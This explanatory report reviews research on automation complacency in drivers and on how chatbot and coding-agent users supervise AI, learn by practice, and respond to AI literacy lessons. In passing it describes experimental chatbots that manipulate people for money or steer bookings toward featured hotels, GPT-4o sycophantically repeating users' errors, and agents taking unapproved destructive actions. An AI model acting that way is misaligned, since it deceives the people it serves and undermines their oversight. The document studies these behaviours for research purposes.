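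Groups A and B also used Pilot Assist very little. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so it represents roughly nine minutes of distraction, and a few minutes of distraction by one driver could change the result. For group A, the rise in distraction was not statistically significant. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. That is correct for the second half of the month, but over the whole month the figures for groups A and B imply slightly less distraction with Pilot Assist.

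The figures for group C are based on about 26 hours with the system and are harder to dismiss. With the system on, these drivers were distracted about a third of the time, roughly twice as much as when they drove without automation. They chose when to turn it on, and some may have done so because the road was quiet or they wanted to eat. Even so, their 90 minutes of individual training, which is more than most car buyers get, did not keep them attentive.

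### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Carmakers also use reminders to keep drivers attentive. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* explains that a reminder usually begins with an alert, and that some cars then take stronger measures, such as braking briefly or stopping the car. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied how 14 people with no experience of partial automation responded to such reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

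At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked the driver's attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected no movement for a short time, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could respond by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became louder and more urgent, until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

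The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

By IIHS's figures, the rate of escalations fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth as drivers learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the alert. The drop doesn't show that they became more attentive, because initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles. Around each reminder, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They let go of the wheel sooner once the alert had stopped.

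The system gave these drivers fast, consistent feedback, and they learned the behaviour it enforced, which was moving the wheel. Mueller concludes that if escalating reminders can change behaviour this quickly, a system that measures attention more directly might teach people to watch the road. The study didn't test such a system, and 14 drivers were too few to show whether the changes led to more crashes.

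Tesla's reminders also led to a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, investigated crashes involving Autopilot and was concerned that its controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more alerts and checks, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part.

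NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate. Some cars had crashed after receiving it. Owners also had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off. When a safeguard is optional, the people who most need it are the least likely to use it.

### What carries over to chatbots

In the spacecraft experiments, a researcher warned all participants shortly before a test that the system could make mistakes, and told them to check it. Many still accepted its first wrong diagnosis. A similar warning in small print under an AI tool's text box is unlikely to work better. The evidence supports letting people experience errors, and some teachers now show pupils examples of AI mistakes.

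Choosing which errors to include in a chatbot course is much harder than choosing them for a course on one machine. The revised version of the simulated spacecraft had nine possible faults, and operators could usually confirm a diagnosis by reading two to four gauges. A chatbot can invent a court case, leave out a symptom, give a dose for the wrong patient or agree with a false belief. If experience with one kind of error protects people mostly against that kind, a lawyer who was once fooled by an invented case may look up every citation and still not notice that the chatbot has left out the most important precedent.

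Operators of the spacecraft could also check the aid against gauges on the same screen, which were correct even when the aid was wrong. Chatbot users often have to find an independent source themselves and judge whether to trust it. The laboratory results look optimistic for chatbots because Reichenbach's students had spent hours learning the system and passed a test before they used the aid, and they could find the evidence against its wrong advice in a few clicks.

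In other ways chatbot users have an easier job. A driver may have only a second or two to respond when the car makes a mistake, but someone who doubts an answer about a diet can wait until tomorrow or ask a pharmacist. Reading an answer is also a single task, and complacency mainly arises when attention is divided. Much of this advantage disappears when a person does something else while an agent works in the background, and users could come to approve frequent prompts as routinely as drivers nudge a steering wheel.

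Airlines and plant operators can also repeat their training. Pilots are licensed, practise engine failures in a simulator and take regular tests, and an airline can ground any who fail. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, includes refresher sessions in a programme to prepare control-room staff for unusual situations. Such training is expensive, but it is feasible because an employer knows who the operators are, what equipment they use and which emergencies they have to handle. Nobody knows in advance who will ask a chatbot about chest pain. An employer could still train staff in a similar way for a narrow use, such as summarising insurance claims, by putting known errors into practice cases and testing again a few months later whether staff catch them.

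## Whether people learn safe use of AI by practice

Anyone can start using a chatbot or agent without training, so many people learn by practice alone. Usage records show that experienced users of Claude get what they want slightly more often than newer ones. But it is unclear how much of the difference comes from practice, and the records do not show whether experienced users have fewer accidents. Experiments suggest that people who practise a task with an AI's help can end up worse at doing it alone than people who practised without help.

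### Six months with a chatbot

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) draws on a sample of one million conversations and API records (records of requests that other software sent to Claude) from one week in February. The report compares people by tenure, meaning how long, or over how many sessions, they have used a product. Experienced users had signed up at least six months earlier, and everyone else counted as new. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

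| Comparison | Experienced users' advantage in success rate |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow task | about 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

The 10% advantage given in the report's summary is a relative figure. The adjustments matter because experienced users and newcomers ask for different things. Experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and the tasks most typical of newcomers included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Comparing people within one task, such as valuing a company, removes much of this difference. Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole job in one instruction.

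But adjusting for task or country cannot show that the people themselves changed. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data. Departures alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody improves. New users then average 60%. If three-quarters of the better half but only a quarter of the weaker half still use Claude six months later, the remaining users average 65%.

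Anthropic acknowledges both explanations and expects to tell them apart better as it collects more data. It will have to follow the same people over time to do that.

### The same people, followed over time

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April through September 2024. They chose people who had no conversations in the first three months of that year and so were probably new. People who used Copilot on more days wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks, much as Anthropic's experienced users succeeded more often. But the heavy users already differed from the others in their earliest conversations.

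Individual Copilot users changed very little. Between the first and last quarters of a person's active days, the complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10% and their rate of completed tasks by 0% to 2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. People also used Copilot for fewer purposes over time. The user base as a whole changed over the six months, mainly because people who joined later had different habits from those who joined earlier. Someone looking only at group averages could mistake this change for learning.

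The measure of completed tasks is weak. A language model rated the conversations, and two people who rated a sample of them agreed with each other on only 62%. Conversations rated as incomplete often had no clear task, such as when the user typed only "Hi". Random rating errors could hide some real improvement, but they would also blur the differences between light and heavy users, which were still easy to see. The data are also from 2024, and averages can hide people who changed in opposite directions.

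In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people and similarly found that users' ways of asking formed early and then changed little.

The Copilot results make it more likely that much of experienced users' 3-to-5-point advantage in Anthropic's data comes from who those users are, but they don't rule out a small effect of practice.

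### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People who use AI agents change how they supervise them as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more frequent with experience, rising from 5% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among the most experienced.

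Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to direct their supervision better. A newcomer who reviews every action before it runs can reject a bad one at the prompt, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. This change would be a sensible response to approval fatigue.

The same figures could also mean that users come to trust the agent more. They may stop watching closely, as many drivers did after a few weeks with partial automation, but still interrupt when the agent is slow or misses the point. The reasons for interrupting lend some support to this explanation. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step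 themselves. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that.

Part of the rise in interruptions could come simply from more sessions using automatic approval. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) to 9%, even though nobody becomes more watchful in either setting. A gap as wide as 1% to 21% seems unlikely, though, so the change in settings is probably only part of the explanation.

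The most experienced users also used Claude Code unusually often. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to switch to the setting they wanted.

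### What would separate better supervision from growing trust

Like the 93% approval rate for prompts, these figures don't measure whether the actions were harmful. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people as they gained experience, and record how many harmful actions the agent attempted and what share the user stopped in time. If users stopped at least as large a share after switching to automatic approval, their supervision would be at least as good as before. If they stopped a smaller share while making more routine corrections, trust would be the better explanation. The timing of interruptions would also help, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a folder doesn't prevent the deletion.

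A company could also run an experiment in which new and experienced users get the same job in a test environment, have the agent attempt a damaging step, and count how many in each group stop it. Research on real approvals is at an early stage. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), nobody had yet studied how developers decide on individual permission requests as they come up during work.

Until such data exist, the best evidence from outside Anthropic is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. Developers who gave their agents more freedom were more likely to do this and no more likely to use other safeguards. This favours growing trust as the explanation,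 since we might expect people who had moved to better-targeted supervision to add other safeguards.

Developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote weren't clearly more careful when approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected the exact changes to each file were more careful with several types of sensitive action.

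Developers who knew about accidents weren't more cautious either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They had suspected that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The result resembles that of the spacecraft experiments, in which a warning had much less effect than a failure people had experienced themselves.

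The survey relies on developers' own reports, and each person answered only once, so it can't show whether anyone's habits changed. Its participants came through social media and a paid research site and don't represent developers in general.

### Knowledge of the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) deals with a different kind of experience. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, how much the user seemed to know about the task. It also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

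| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other ratings) |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and separate people in software jobs from everyone else. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

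The ratings measure domain expertise, not how long someone has used the agent. By Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can say exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner at that task. Someone could therefore still be rated a novice after hundreds of sessions. The study gives no reason to think that more sessions with an agent would by themselves turn a novice into an intermediate.

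In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other jobs (34% versus 29%).

These results are partly circular because Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. Another sign was what the user asked Claude to verify, and people who ask for tests leave more of the evidence that verified success requires. Missing tests can't explain the whole gap, though, because it is still 14 or 15 points for partial success, which doesn't depend on such evidence. A better study would test people's knowledge before they started work.

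### Success is not safety

These success rates measure whether people got what they asked for, which may not have been good for them. If ChatGPT correctly told the man with bromism that bromide can replace chloride, a model that rated the conversation might well have marked it a success. A password can also leak during a session that achieves what the user wanted.

Abandoning a task isn't always a bad result. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. A novice who gives up on repairing a database may have wasted an afternoon, but could have lost the data by continuing to approve commands. Giving up halfway, however, might leave a system broken.

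Skilled users may also expose themselves to more risk. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. If the agent overstepped once in every 1,000 actions, it would do so after about one in 83 expert messages and one in 200 novice messages. Experts would have to catch more than half of these mistakes to have as few accidents per message as novices who caught none.

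Stakes also matter in chat, where experienced users bring more of their work. Higher stakes could cancel the advantage of experience, just as they could cancel the advantage of a better model. If 50 of every 100 conversations failed for new users and 46 for experienced ones, experienced users would lose their advantage if their average failure did about 9% more harm. Most failed conversations probably waste only time, so the number of accidents could rise or fall without visibly changing the success rate.

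All the usage data here come from Anthropic, which sells the products it is studying, except for the Copilot conversations and those from WildChat, the public collection that Zhu and colleagues used. Anthropic is the only source on changes in how people supervise agents. Most of its agent data come from software work, where people can test the result. Anthropic warns that people who use other companies' agents may behave differently, and that users may be slower to move away from approving each action in fields where the output is harder to check.

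In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish results that embarrassed the company. Claude sorted the conversations using questions the researchers wrote, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic says that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The three groups studied collaboration, feelings and time saved, but none measured accidents. To test whether people learn safe use by practice, a study would need to link accidents to the number of sessions each user had completed beforehand.

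### Practising with an assistant

Practice with AI could also affect what people can do without it, and people need some of that skill to check the AI's answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. They gave randomly chosen participants an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for a set of practice problems, then removed it without warning. Everyone then did three more problems alone and could skip any without penalty. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

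| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after practice with AI | Solved alone, after practice without AI | Skipped, with AI | Skipped, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, though this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

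Of the two experiments on fractions, the second is better. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI, while equally weak participants in the group with AI could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In the second, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the practice. The difference between the groups in problems solved then shrank from 16 points to 6.

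These results may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. People without the assistant had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems by hand, while many in the other group had not. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 10 points lower at the end than on the opening test, while scores in the group without AI hardly changed. But the opening test had only the simplest problems, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone forgot how to do fractions.

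How people used the assistant seems to matter, though participants chose this for themselves. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the group with AI, solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no assistant. Neither of these groups had any help, so the people who chose not to use the assistant were probably better at fractions or more motivated. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints.

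Nobody tested the participants again the next day, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The experiments therefore show a loss within minutes on a task that people had little reason to care about.

### Four weeks of help with fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer, with three sessions over four weeks at MIT. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed the study properly. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

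The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell 15.3 points from week 0 to week 4, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes.

The tests at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot that day, are a better measure of lasting skill. Accuracy on these tests was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper decline at the end of sessions came partly from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point decline as a comparison with people's performance before the study started, which makes the loss sound more lasting than the start-of-session tests suggest.

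The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. Four weeks of judging headlines might have made people bored and careless with or without AI. The results are therefore good evidence that participants did not learn to spot fakes from the chatbot, but only weak evidence that it made them worse at it.

In both this study and the fraction experiments, the assistant was almost always right. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solutions in advance, and Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that their chatbot had misjudged. Participants therefore had little chance to learn from catching errors. The experiments measure how well people do a task alone. It remains unknown whether months of ordinary use make people better or worse at noticing an AI's mistakes.

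People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether they are learning. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey to usage records from about 9,700 Claude users and found that those who delegated the most felt their skills were growing in value. They may be right about what employers will pay for, but that does not mean they can do the work, or check it, without Claude. In the MIT study, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical and came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, but accuracy across the whole group did not improve.

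## Whether AI literacy teaching changes behaviour

If practice alone doesn't make people safe users, schools and employers can try to teach them. Short lessons have made people more selective about their requests, more willing to ask follow-up questions and harder for a chatbot to persuade. There is much less evidence that lessons help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and some lessons seem mainly to have made people trust the tool less.

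### Showing pupils the errors

*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the training organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommends the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

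Charleston's school district is giving teachers and older pupils a course on how AI tools work. The course shows how a chatbot can invent studies for a research paper and advises pupils to verify every fact. In Utah, the state's AI education specialist trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's teachers. That figure does not measure whether anyone now catches more errors.

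AI literacy has no agreed syllabus. According to The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026), some schools teach pupils to write prompts and examine the results, some cover risks to society such as misinformation, and some have pupils build their own apps. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy includes knowing when not to use AI. Kristina Yamada, of Utah's board of education, would tell older pupils that they can use ChatGPT to write code but must be able to fix it when it stops working. To follow her advice, pupils would have to learn programming as well as learn about AI, which fits the evidence that much of the benefit comes from working knowledge of the task.

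The New York Times' *The lesson of AI literacy class* describes a high school that treats AI like a car. The comparison sets a high standard, because learner drivers practise beside an experienced driver and must then pass a test.

The map demonstration has an advantage over a warning because people see the tool fail. In experiments on operator training, seeing a failure worked better than hearing about one, but it protected people mostly against failures of the same kind. People who know some geography can spot "Sopth" at a glance, but they could still miss an invented study because it looks just like a real one. Teachers will also need new examples as AI tools get better at drawing maps.

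### Less trust without better judgement

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen pupils read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then got eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT, and half of the solutions were wrong. Pupils could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four others.

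Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The table shows each group separately.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about ChatGPT's limits | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Read a general introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

Pupils who had read about the limits rejected nearly twice as many right answers as the others (36.8% compared with 19.1%), a statistically significant difference. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but this could easily be due to chance. They were therefore worse overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, though 36 pupils are too few to establish that the text was the cause.

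Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general distrust of ChatGPT, because distrust should also have reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. But their data can't rule out such a reduction. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the change, from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they seem to have been more sceptical and not better at judging the answers.

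Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The puzzles came from a competition for younger pupils, and on harder subjects a user who correctly distrusts a chatbot may have even less idea what to believe instead.

Another experiment casts doubt on teaching people to be suspicious. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes research by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Encouraging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

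Some short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which means that people got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In another, by Chiang and Yin, a short text warning that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a real chatbot.

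Chiang and Yin warned people where the model was weak, which is more useful than reminding them that AI makes mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose giving the public lessons that correct particular misconceptions about language models, along with simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform.

A trial on health questions shows that a lesson can reduce trust selectively. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, and analysed responses from 592 of them. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. People then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions. For higher-risk questions, the average rating was about 2.4 out of 5 after the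 animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. For lower-risk questions, the lessons made no difference.

A lesson in abstaining should produce this pattern. But the trial measured intentions, and people who say they wouldn't ask a chatbot about chest pain might still do so when they have it at night. The lesson also helps only if people recognise a question as risky.

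### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

People also need judgement when a chatbot is used to get something from them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 American adults play the part of a language model to learn how developers train one. For about 15 minutes, they predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward. Another 133 people watched a video on the history of AI.

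Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one used any means to get money for no particular cause, and one helped to book a hotel but gave priority to certain "featured" hotels. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the role-play. If a chatbot persuades 50 people in 100 without the role-play, odds 42% lower mean that it persuades about 37, so the number of people persuaded falls by less than 42%. The result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower odds.

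The chatbots' success rate fell in all three situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether honest or manipulative. They also see some signs that it helped people tell the two apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and no real money changed hands.

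Role-play participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did. This result is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues find it encouraging because they class the hotel recommendations as ethical persuasion, but the chatbot was steering customers towards particular hotels. People's ability to tell good recommendations from bad is hard to measure here because there is no correct choice about a donation or a hotel booking. A better test would have the same chatbot recommend a good hotel to some people and a bad one to others.

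### Asking better questions

A lesson may affect pupils' requests more than their judgement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and why they fail. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it or continued the conversation if necessary.

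Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the necessary information and half left out something important, as participants in the Oxford experiment had left out symptoms. The problems were on paper, so pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
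|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The differences in accepting incomplete prompts, follow-up questions and final scores were statistically significant. The discrimination measure, applied to prompts instead of answers, is 22.9 points for the workshop group and 12.5 for the other group. Clerc and colleagues used a different measure of how well pupils told good prompts from incomplete ones, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act when they noticed a problem.

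The workshop may also have made pupils better at revising prompts. When pupils who hadn't attended it replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' scores showed no such drop. Distrusting a good prompt can therefore lead to worse answers when someone doesn't know which information to keep.

The evidence that the workshop helped pupils judge answers is less clear. Workshop pupils were more likely than the others to judge answers to good prompts differently from answers to incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as more accurate judgement, but they did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, and used the quality of the prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the answer. A pupil who had just learned that vague prompts get poor answers could mark down an answer because of the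 prompt, without noticing anything wrong in the answer.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so differences between classes could explain part of the results, including the one-point gap in final scores. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI, two skills that matter a great deal for safety.

A user's own mistakes can also carry over from the request into the answer. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a study of this with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for an imaginary survival situation, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. GPT-4o recommended more wrong items to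 participants who had started with more of them. When it repeated more of a person's errors, their final ranking was worse.

Participants did two of these tasks before training and two afterwards. All of them watched a video explaining sycophancy. Then 28 learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. Relative to the change in the first group, GPT-4o became much less likely to place the second group's wrong items at the exact ranks those users had chosen. But it did not repeat significantly fewer of the wrong items overall, and neither group's final rankings became significantly more accurate.

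Koyuturk and colleagues write that the training improved the AI's advice. They base this on the reduced copying of ranks, and report no gain in how closely the advice matched experts' rankings. The group that learned to avoid sycophancy had also started with an ordering of wrong items closer to GPT-4o's, so some of the later drop might have happened anyway. The researchers haven't yet analysed which recommended techniques people used, so it is unclear whether the techniques failed or people didn't follow them. The experiment didn't measure how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions, but the unchanged accuracy gives no sign that they got better at telling them apart.

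### Knowing the limits and acting on them

Some critics think AI literacy addresses the wrong problem. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, argues that knowing a chatbot is a mechanism doesn't protect people from harmful attachment to it, because the trouble often lies in what they want. This is plausible for a lonely person who knows the chatbot is a program and still wants its company. It explains less about the Estonian pupils, who had no reason to want a wrong answer to a maths puzzle, though they may have wanted to avoid the work of solving it.

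Puppart and Aru's explanation fits the puzzles better. They argue that users tend to save mental effort, and that a confident answer lets them do so. Pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limits spent no more time on their decisions than the others. They did report learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits. Many may have known about the limits already, in which case they learned little from the lesson that could have changed their behaviour.

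The trials give good reason to distrust people's own ratings of their AI knowledge. In France, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their final scores. The American role-play raised people's self-rated AI literacy, but those ratings did not explain why the chatbots persuaded fewer of them. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly were slightly worse at judging their own performance.

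Knowledge of AI may still be useful, since a self-rating may measure confidence more than knowledge. Puppart and Aru cite research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less overreliance and less underreliance. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar. The extremely familiar clinicians may have used better judgement, or they may have rejected good recommendations. Neither comparison shows how teaching the less knowledgeable group would affect their behaviour.

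### Whether short lessons are a fair test

The trials that recorded behaviour with a language model were all brief, and most tested people straight after the lesson. They are a poor test of what a school could teach in a year, because the teaching amounted to a few minutes of reading.

| Trial | People analysed | Length of lesson | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 | About 4 minutes of reading | None |
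| Clerc and colleagues | 116 | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 | About 15 minutes | None, apart from a survey |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | 60 | Two videos | None |

Clerc and colleagues don't expect two hours of teaching to produce stable expertise, but they think it can introduce habits that pupils begin to use. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes their trial as initial evidence for short training, but acknowledges that the study was small and the gains modest. The organisation provides such training, so it has an interest in the result. Puppart and Aru, however, expect that even a larger trial of instructional texts like theirs would find no large effect.

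Both views could be right, because the workshop and the text differed in teaching method as well as length. Pupils in France practised on a chatbot and corrected poor requests, while pupils in Estonia only read. The comparison weakly suggests that practice matters, but the trials also measured different skills in different age groups.

Longer courses might achieve more, but their effects could fade. The annual security course at UC San Diego Health is a discouraging precedent, since employees who had just taken it fell for fake emails as often as those who were overdue to take it. Adults who start using a chatbot at home are unlikely to take a long course, so for many people the realistic choice is between a short lesson and no lesson.

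A stronger trial would need many more people. Given how much the Estonian pupils varied, researchers would need about 130 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in how often people accept wrong answers. They would need still more if they assigned whole classes instead of individuals. The test should come several months after the lesson, include kinds of error the lesson didn't cover, and record how many right answers people reject.

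### The duty to teach staff under the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to address AI literacy since February 2025. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work. Under the original wording, both had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operated AI on their behalf. The measures had to take account of what people already knew and the setting where they used the system.

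The duty in Article 4 doesn't extend to the general public. A hospital that uses an AI system has to consider whether its nurses understand it, but no one would have to teach a man who asks a chatbot about table salt at home.

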